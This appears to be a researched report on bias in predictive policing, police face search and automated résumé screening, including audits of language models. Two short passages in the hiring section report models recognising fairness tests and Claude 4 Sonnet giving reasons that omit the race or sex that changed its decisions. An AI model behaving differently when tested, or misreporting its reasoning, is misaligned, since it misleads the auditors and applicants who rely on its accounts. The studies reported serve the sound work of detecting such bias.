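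The experiment was also a poor test for a feedback loop. Any extra crimes that officers found on algorithm days went into police records that the analysts could also use, so a loop could have affected both kinds of map. And if the analysts were already sending too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods, an algorithm that did the same would look unbiased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were biased in the first place, and that they had no data on stops and searches. They are pessimistic about using the method with arrests or with crimes that police have discretion over. They also disclosed that two of the three authors were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

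### Where the forecasts sent police

PredPol left its forecasts for dozens of police departments on an unsecured server. The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million of them, from 38 American cities and counties. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reported that areas with few predictions tended to be whiter and richer, and that many of them went years without any.

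The reporters compared the most-targeted 5% of neighbourhoods in each jurisdiction with the jurisdiction as a whole. Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the population in the most-targeted neighbourhoods in 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, while white residents did in only eight. In Salisbury, Maryland, the typical neighbourhood was about 26% Black, and the most-targeted ones were at least 51% Black. Poor households were also overrepresented in the most-targeted neighbourhoods of 27 jurisdictions.

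These figures show who lived where PredPol recommended patrols, but they can't show whether the forecasts exaggerated crime there, because nobody has a complete count of crime. The company knew about the pattern. In 2018 a team led by one of its founders calculated that PredPol would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The team found a way to reduce the disparity, though it made the forecasts less accurate. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted the change because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods".

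Whether extra patrols protect a neighbourhood depends partly on whether the forecasts are right. The Markup could check the forecasts only in Plainfield, the one department that provided enough data on where its officers had been. Of 23,631 predictions for places that no officer visited, fewer than 100 matched the type, place and shift of a reported crime, a success rate below 0.5%.

That rate was bound to be low, because Plainfield had only 336 reports of the relevant crimes in about ten months. Even if each had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been about 1.4%. PredPol predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%. Plainfield's police said they never used the forecasts to direct patrols, so deterrence by patrols is unlikely to explain the failed predictions. The result covers only one small city in one year.

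Heavy policing can harm residents even when it leads to no arrests. The Markup cites a New York study, which was not about PredPol, in which extra policing of crime hot spots lowered Black boys' performance at school. When The Markup asked the other 37 departments whether any arrest had resulted directly from a prediction, none could name one. There is good evidence that the software directed police attention unequally, but little evidence of how much its forecasts changed what police did.

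### Crime prediction after PredPol

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

Crime forecasting is expanding in Britain. Amnesty International UK found that at least 33 police forces had used crime prediction, 32 of them to predict where crime would happen. Quinn, reporting on the same research, writes that 11 forces had profiled individuals. In August 2025 the UK government announced an AI-supported crime map of England and Wales, due by 2030, that would combine data from police, councils and social services. *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*, from UKRI, the national research funding agency, lists knife crime, theft and anti-social behaviour among the targets.

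How exposed the map is to feedback will depend on which records it uses. Victims report most of the thefts on record, but police usually have to search people to find out who is carrying a knife. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), which uses West Midlands Police's knife-crime model as an example, lists an uneven increase in stop and search among the risks of such forecasts.

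In an early example of predictions about individuals, Chicago police kept a "heat list" of about 400 people they expected to be involved in violence. In 2013 a commander visited one of them, Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. Predictions about individuals have led to stricter rules in the European Union. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on personality traits.

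The word "solely" allows systems that also use other evidence. The Act also allows AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. The ban covers predictions about people, so it generally does not cover software that forecasts crime by place, as PredPol did. The ban does not apply to British police.

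## Suspects: police face search in Britain and the United States

Police use face search to find a suspect when they have a picture of someone they can't identify, perhaps from a shop's security camera or a witness's phone. Software looks for similar faces in a database of people whose names the authorities already have, so an innocent person can become a suspect just by resembling the culprit. British forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database (PND), according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of its software. The PND holds roughly 19 million custody photographs, which police take when they detain someone.

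### From a picture to a list of names

Researchers call the suspect's picture the probe and the database the gallery. A neural network converts each face into a template, a long list of numbers. Its developers train it on photographs of people whose identities they know, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people do not. In a search, the software compares the probe's template with every template in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score. It then returns a candidate list with the highest scores at the top. Police can limit the length of the list and set a threshold so that only faces scoring above it appear.

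Without a threshold, the software nearly always returns somebody, even if the person in the picture has never been arrested. Even with a threshold, it can leave out the right person, or return someone else when the right person isn't in the gallery. Testers measure the second error with the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return at least one face.

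That rate depends heavily on the size of the gallery. If *f* is the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *N* photographs is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Suppose *f*, the chance of wrongly matching photographs of two different people, is one in a million. If the person searched for isn't in the gallery, a search of 180,000 photographs has about a 16% chance of producing a false match. A search of 19 million almost always produces at least one, and the average is 19.

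A false match harms the lookalike in the gallery, while the person in the picture stays unidentified. In Britain, the gallery holds people the police have detained before, which may include people who were never convicted. If police arrest one group more readily than another, more of that group's innocent members are in the gallery and can turn up as candidates, even if the software works equally well on every face.

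### Who gets mismatched

The best-known study of unequal errors in face analysis is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified faces as male or female; it did not test face search. Buolamwini and Gebru used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, because the usual benchmarks contained so few dark-skinned women. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

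These figures are error rates for guessing a person's sex, though people often cite them as error rates for police searches. A program can be bad at guessing a woman's sex and still be good at telling her apart from other women. The study did show that companies were selling products without noticing very high error rates for one group. All three companies reduced those errors after the results came out, and Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell to about 1.5%.

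Evidence on matching itself comes mainly from NIST, the US standards institute, which tests algorithms that developers submit. Its 2019 report on demographic differences found that the rate of false positives, where an algorithm matches two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person, often varied by a factor of less than three. In high-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans.

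False positive rates in American police photographs were highest for American Indians and were also elevated for African American and Asian people, according to a summary by Explore AI Ethics (2019). Rates were higher for women than for men, though sex made less difference than race. They were also higher for children and the elderly.

These gaps varied widely between algorithms. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that the most accurate search algorithms of 2019 had "undetectable" differences in false positives. This suggests that large gaps are not inevitable, but some good systems still have them. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a face-comparison vendor, cites a Federation of American Scientists finding about the top-performing system as of March 2025. Its false positive rate for West African women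 over 65 was 358 times its rate for men from Eastern Europe between 35 and 50.

That comparison is between two extreme groups, and a ratio doesn't show how common the errors are. If the men's rate were one in 10 million comparisons, the women's would be about one in 28,000. That rate would hardly matter for unlocking a phone, but searching a gallery of 100,000 such women for another woman from the same group would return three or four false matches on average.

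### Training data, photographs and old software

Poor photographs cannot explain most of the gap in false positives. In one set of tests, NIST compared 195 billion pairs of portraits and reported how often people from different countries were falsely matched. The 883,356 portraits came from immigration offices and were all high-quality and frontal, with white backgrounds, so blur should not have affected the results.

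Image quality affects missed matches more than false ones. In police mugshots, the rate of missed matches was lowest for white and African American faces, but in lower-quality border photographs it was generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. A camera that underexposes dark skin loses detail the software needs.

The strongest sign that training data matters comes from algorithms developed in China. Several of them had low false positive rates for East Asian faces in NIST's 2019 tests, the reverse of the usual pattern. Their developers had presumably trained them on more East Asian faces. This would help because a network that has seen few Black women during training, for example, learns little about what distinguishes one from another. Their templates end up close together, so two strangers get a high similarity score. This explanation, known as representation bias, is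 inferred from the results, because NIST did not have the developers' training data.

The buyer's choices also affect bias. The PND uses software from the German company Cognitec, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* found that it was running version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec's marketing manager said that upgrades since then had "significantly minimized bias". This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is right, updating the software would have reduced the bias in British police searches in 2025.

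### Testing the Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) is the most detailed public test of the PND's software. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

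The laboratory ran 3,513 searches in which another photograph of the volunteer was in the gallery. With no threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of them. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches in which the volunteer was not in the gallery, so anyone the software returned was a false match. The table gives the share of searches that returned the right person at each threshold, followed by the false positive identification rates.

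| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

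Public attention went to the figures at 0.80. They amount to 4 false alerts per 10,000 searches for white subjects who are not in the gallery, 400 for Asian subjects and 550 for Black subjects. The number is 990 for Black women and 40 for Black men.

The white rate at that threshold has a standard error as large as the rate itself, which suggests that every false alert for white subjects came from a single volunteer. One more or one fewer such volunteer would greatly change the ratio between Black and white subjects, so its exact value of about 138 is unreliable, though the gap is far too large to be chance.

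The ratio is also a poor guide to which setting is worse. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 cuts the ratio from 138 to about 4, but the difference between the two rates grows from 5 percentage points to 39. At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software returned the right person less often for Black subjects (87%) than for white (91%) or Asian (98%) subjects.

The Home Office refused to tell reporters which threshold the police use. But it stated in its own summary that the software returned a true match in over 99% of searches at the operational setting, which strongly suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the laboratory's table. It also described the software as more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", which understates the results in the last three rows of the table.

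None of these rates applies directly to real searches, because the PND is about 100 times as large as the test gallery and has a different demographic mix. False candidates mostly belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture. If the PND's photographs follow the arrest figures the laboratory cites, it has about six times as many pictures of Black women as the test gallery and 84 times as many of white women. The extra lookalikes would raise the false positive rate for both groups, but by more for white women, so the ratio between them would probably shrink.

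Who ends up on the lists also depends on whose pictures the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the demographic mix of the probes matched that of arrests. Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the false top candidates. Asian men would be 7% of the people searched for and 27% of the false top candidates, while white men would be 69% and 29%, respectively. Part of this disparity is due to the balanced gallery, which had far fewer white men for the software to confuse than the PND does.

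### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the public did. In September 2024 they learned from an earlier laboratory review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces nationally, ordered a higher threshold for matches. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from council documents, that the council reversed the decision the next month. The higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

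That fall does not measure how many useful leads the police lost, because a potential match can be the wrong person. Suppose the council moved the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, and the software found the right person as often as it did in the laboratory. If the 14% of searches that still returned a potential match had all found the right person, about 15% of searches would have been for people in the database. The software would also have found almost all of those people at the lower threshold, but 41 of every 56 potential matches would have been false.

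The forces can reasonably reply that the laboratory used clear photographs. Blurred security footage lowers the scores even of true matches, so a high threshold could have removed many real suspects, and a missed match can leave a burglary or a rape unsolved. To settle the matter, the police would need to count how many of the lost matches officers had later confirmed. The laboratory's figures also suggest that a compromise was available. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the true-match rate by 1.6 percentage points and removed almost nine-tenths of the false positives for Black women.

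The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, met regularly with the Home Office and the police, but nobody told it about the bias. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing".

The Home Office mainly defends the software by saying that it makes no decisions. Search results count as intelligence rather than evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and both are supposed to look for other evidence before acting. The department also bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the police reissued their training and guidance. The laboratory did not test how well people catch the software's mistakes, so its results do not show whether human review makes the bias harmless.

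### What the human check caught

In January 2026 police in Southampton handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at the home he shares with his parents. They held him for nearly ten hours and released him at 2am. Thames Valley Police had used facial recognition software to search for the suspect in a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city Choudhury had never visited, and the software had returned Choudhury's photograph. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the suspect was also of South Asian heritage and that Choudhury thought the suspect looked ten years younger than him.

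Thames Valley Police said that a human visual assessment had also contributed to the arrest (People of Color in Tech, 2026). That doesn't help the Home Office's case, because it means the safeguard was in place and failed. A month before the arrest, the association of elected police and crime commissioners had said in response to the laboratory's findings that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case (APCC, 2025). It added that this was "more by luck than design", as quoted by Choudhury's solicitor in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026).

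A reviewer might approve a bad match because the software returns only people who resemble the suspect, and most people are not very good at comparing strangers' faces. The reviewer also learns to trust the software because it is usually right, which can lead to automation bias. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women at the 0.80 setting, half of them for women who are in the gallery. At the laboratory's rates, about 497 searches will return the right woman and 50 will return only wrong ones, so a reviewer who approves every match will be right about nine times out of ten.

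The police inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. UK police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, CaraComp reports. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some acted on a match without doing enough to corroborate it. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the result. Users also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

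The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that police had kept custody photographs in the search gallery that they should have deleted. Police did not always log their searches, so a person who becomes a suspect may never learn why. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches by November 2025, but the incomplete logs make this weak evidence that none occurred. The council's documents do not show how many people officers questioned because of a false match.

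### A better algorithm and a promised law

The replacement algorithm comes from the French company Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same volunteers, every true match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored above 3,051. Idemia's scale is different from Cognitec's. With a threshold anywhere between those scores, the algorithm made no mistakes, so its accuracy did not differ between groups.

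This is a large improvement, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) goes too far in calling the algorithm "without bias". At a threshold of 2,010, the algorithm returned a false match in 9.1% of searches for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though there were too few volunteers for the differences by race and sex to be statistically significant. At a threshold of 7,727, well above the ideal range, it missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, a statistically significant difference.

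The safe range may also be narrower in practice. A gallery of 19 million will contain closer lookalikes than one of 180,000, which raises the highest false scores, and poor security footage lowers the lowest true scores. If the two overlap, police will again have to choose between losing leads and accepting more false matches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test allows for that choice by treating later changes to the national settings as operational policy for the police. The council reversed the higher threshold in 2024 through the same kind of policy decision.

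The new algorithm is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test it in operation early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it would come into use that year. By November 2026 the department promised that forces could roll it out "from next year".

At the same time, the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for police who use face recognition, and an independent body to monitor them. Police technologies would need independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and the new body could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. How much this helps will depend on whether the rules cover settings as well as software, because an algorithm can pass a bias test at one threshold and police can then run it at another.

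### A lookalike in the photo lineup

American police often search a larger pool of innocent people, because some galleries include driving licence photographs. In 2018 someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit, and the Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through a face search. The search returned an old licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb. Detroit police put his picture in a lineup with five others and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

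The lineup added little independent evidence to the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then compared his photograph with her memory of the same video.

This problem affects even real eyewitnesses. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit out of a lineup 60% of the time when he is there, and pick an innocent suspect who fits the description 5% of the time. If police thought there was an even chance that they had the right man, a positive identification raises it to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or 92%. Now suppose the innocent suspect is a close lookalike found by software, and witnesses pick him 40% of the time. The same identification raises the chance only to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.40), or 60%. A detective who doesn't adjust for this will be far too confident. When the culprit isn't in the gallery, the problem gets worse as the software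 gets better at finding similar faces.

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant when a face search returned Robert Dillon, who lived some 300 miles away, as a "93%" match. Witnesses picked him from a photo lineup, and officers arrested him in 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the case. The score measures how similar two pictures are. The chance that they show the same person also depends on how many people are in the gallery and how likely the culprit is to be one of them, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the match is correct.

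Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used a face search to identify Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, as a suspect in a bank fraud. Officers arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Detectives could have asked for those records before seeking a warrant.

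These mistakes were fairly obvious. Choudhury, Dillon and Lipps all lived far from the crimes they were suspected of, which should have made detectives more suspicious of the matches. Checking their alibis would have been much less trouble than arresting them. But checking takes time, and detectives who get a name from a computer can feel that the investigation is nearly finished.

Nobody knows how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests. In January 2025, The Washington Post counted at least eight such arrests in the United States, and others, including Lipps's, have become known since. All such counts are minimums, because police do not always disclose that they used a face search, and someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never find out that police used one.

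### Can anyone blame the training data?

Several of the Americans wrongly arrested after face searches are white, so an unbiased algorithm would not have prevented every one of these arrests. These cases are consistent with the evidence of racial bias, because a system with lower error rates for white people will still make some mistakes about them, particularly if police search for many white suspects.

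One can estimate how much difference the bias makes for a group, but not which individual false alerts it caused. At the 0.80 setting in the British test, 546 of every 550 false alerts for Black subjects would not have happened if their error rate had been the same as for white subjects. At 0.70, the share is about 77%. These estimates include everything that makes the error rates differ, and training data is only one possible cause.

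It is even harder to establish what caused a single match, such as Williams's. The network may have learned too little about Black men's faces, the video may have been too dim and grainy, he may have really resembled the person in it, or all of these may have contributed. To find out, someone would have to retrain the same network on more balanced data and rerun the original search on the same gallery. Outsiders don't have the network or the data. Another company's algorithm might give a different result, but it would also differ in many ways besides its training data.

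Some campaigners think accuracy is the wrong focus. Guariglia (2025) wrote *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that considers the technology too dangerous for police even if it is fully accurate. An accurate system would make it easier to track people who have done nothing wrong. But it would also have spared Choudhury his night in custody, so there is reason to fix errors even while people disagree about whether police should use the technology.

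Williams sued Detroit with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and in June 2024 the city settled, paying him $300,000 and agreeing to new rules for its police. They may no longer arrest someone on a face search alone, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. Before holding a lineup, they need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. Police can follow these rules without knowing why a match was wrong. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's limits, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. The settlement binds only Detroit, and Lipps was arrested on Fargo's warrant about a year later.

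## Job applicants: résumé screeners that learn from past hiring and web text

An employer or college never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done, so designers of screening software have often used past selectors' choices as the label. A program then counts as accurate when it agrees with the people it replaces, and if those people discriminated, an accurate program will too. A London medical school used a program of this kind in the 1980s, and Amazon tried to build one in the 2010s. Many employers now use language models, which can be biased without being trained on any hiring decisions.

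### An admissions program that copied its assessors

In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School received about 2,500 applications a year and rejected three-quarters of them without an interview. About 70% of the people it interviewed got an offer, so the initial screening mattered most. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, studied how he and his colleagues screened applications and wrote a program to imitate them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. He wanted to save time and make the assessors' decisions more consistent. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the assessors, and it agreed with their gradings 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 it was doing all the initial screening.

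The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It deducted 15 points from applicants with non-European names and an average of three points from women.

William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns about discrimination in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Two years later Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, happened to pass Evans's office while Evans was processing applications. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking Evans to enter an applicant as a white man, which produced a score of 19, and then to change the same applicant to a non-white woman, which produced 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans explained that the school would interview the man and reject the woman. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

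Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality. The commission published its findings in February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988).

As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their race or sex, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 British Medical Journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The school tried to contact people who might have been harmed, and it offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

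Most of those 60 would probably have done no better with the human assessors, since the program had learned its penalties from them. The editorial also pointed out that St George's admitted more ethnic minority students than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster. Other schools may have discriminated more, but their assessors had not written down a points penalty for foreign names. Internal reviewers at St George's had noticed the rules but accepted Franglen's assurance that they made little difference.

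### Amazon's résumé ranker

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on interviews with five people who knew the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models rated applicants from one to five stars. They learned from ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, most of them from men.

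By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were biased against women. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills, which most applicants listed, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

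The labels may have been the real problem in Amazon's case, which is a popular example of unrepresentative data. A shortage of women's résumés would not be enough to make a model penalise the word "women's". Suppose that 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each. The word would carry no information about who got hired, so penalising it would not help a model predict hiring. It would help if Amazon had hired a smaller share of the women. A penalty could also arise if the models scored people on how closely they resembled earlier candidates, who were mostly men. Dastin's sources did not explain exactly what the models predicted.

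Engineers changed the models to treat those terms neutrally, but they could not rule out that other terms would have the same effect. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random.

It is unknown whether the tool kept any woman from being hired. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had seen its recommendations.

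### What a language model brings with it

An employer can use a language model to screen résumés without training it on past hiring decisions. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) explains that these models learn from large collections of internet text, which contain stereotypes and the effects of past inequality. If men's names appear near the word "engineer" more often than women's do, the model can pick up that association. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, partly to discourage prejudice. This training can weaken an association learned from web text, but it can also overcorrect.

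Employers can screen résumés with two kinds of language model. A chat model reads a job advert and a résumé and answers a question, such as whether to interview the applicant. An embedding model turns each document into a long list of numbers, much as face search does with a face. The software then ranks résumés by how similar their numbers are to those of the job description, usually with this formula:

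similarity = (*r* · *d*) / (|*r*| |*d*|)

Here *r* and *d* are the lists for the résumé and the job description, and the result is 1 when they point in the same direction. Adding a name to a résumé changes *r* slightly. If a recruiter reads only the top 10% of the ranking, that change can determine whether anyone reads the résumé.

Researchers test both kinds of model with paired résumés, a method that economists developed to test employers. The two résumés have identical qualifications and differ only in a detail such as the name, so a consistent difference in results must come from that detail. This is what Collier did at St George's with a single applicant. With *n* pairs, the gap in callbacks is:

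gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

where *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant gets a callback, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named applicant does. Names are an imperfect signal of race, because they also suggest social class and how foreign someone is.

### From favouring white names to favouring Black ones

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes the most quoted audit, a 2024 test of three general-purpose embedding models. Wilson and Caliskan put 80 different names on 554 résumés, ranked them against 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and checked which names were overrepresented in the top 10%. White names had a significant lead in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names led in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. In comparisons between Black men's and white men's names, the white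 men's names led every time.

These percentages count the tests in which one group came out ahead, whether by a lot or a little. They do not mean that white applicants were chosen 85% of the time or that the models rejected every Black man.

The choice of names also had a large effect. To match the American population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. When the names were equally common, the result reversed, with the models favoring Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may have been reacting partly to how rare a name is. That would not help a real applicant with a rare name, but it makes the original result weaker evidence of prejudice against Black people as such.

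Chat models have changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 of them on 24,024 pairs of candidates each, using 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all 24,024 pairs. It also favoured men by 1.92 points.

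None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names significantly, even after a correction for the number of models tested. The largest gap, 3.01 points, was in Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model. Most of the later models also favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's newest model in the test, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

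Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the web-text stage. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of their models dates from before 2024. Even GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs.

### How the set-up changes the result

Employers word their prompts differently, and the wording can matter more than the choice of model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with short, simple prompts that told models not to discriminate, and the gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

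When the prompt included details about Meta, three leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates with the same résumé. The gap for a smaller model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. Asking the leading models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap across the main tests was about 12 points. Every gap favoured Black and female candidates.

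Phrases on Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds don't appear to explain the gap, which remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks removed them.

The models' explanations would not have exposed the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either one. A rejected applicant who asked for the reasons would have received a plausible account of their qualifications.

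The team did find a repair that worked better than instructions. While a model reads a résumé, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers found the direction, *u*, in which the average activations for white and Black applicants differed, and the midpoint, *m*, between the two averages. They then moved every activation *v* to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *m*)*u*

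If the average position along *u* were 6 for one group and 2 for the other, everyone's position would become 4, and the rest of the activation would stay the same. The researchers did the same for sex. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below one point. But this method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could use it only on openly available models. An employer that pays to use a commercial model over the internet would have to ask the developer to do it.

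A newer audit found almost no bias. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated candidates one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

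The order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as race. The candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, roughly twice the largest effect of race on that measure, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Models can also detect that someone is testing them. When the four candidates were identical except for their names, the models ranked them as tied every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually described a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised other tests by varying the candidates' qualifications, and the models volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time. Racial gaps were still too small to detect. Extra hiring data let the researchers rule out a racial penalty of more than about a twentieth of a place in the ranking.

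These results may be compatible. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias with simple prompts. The 2026 models might favour some groups if given a company description and told to be selective, or developers may have since fixed the problem. The new audit cannot settle this, and it used only 12 basic résumés.

Older studies disagree for similar reasons. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) randomly assigned names to about 361,000 fictitious résumés, and Karvonen and Marks describe the biases it found as mild, at 1% to 2%. Vohra and Ravikiran list earlier audits that found favouritism towards minorities and others that found penalties, even among audits in which the models judged applicants one at a time.

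The evidence no longer supports a general claim that language models discriminate against Black applicants or women in hiring, but it does not support calling them fair either. Giving Black or female candidates extra interviews is also unequal treatment, and an employer that tests a model with one prompt learns little about how it will behave with another.

### Details other than names

Even without a name, a résumé contains clues to an applicant's race and sex. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to résumés without names. Models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. These colleges also differ in prestige, but the repair that removed racial information reduced the gap, which suggests that race explained much of it. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings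 for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tested nine embedding models on people's biographies. All nine encoded substantial information about gender, and deleting gendered words did not fully remove it.

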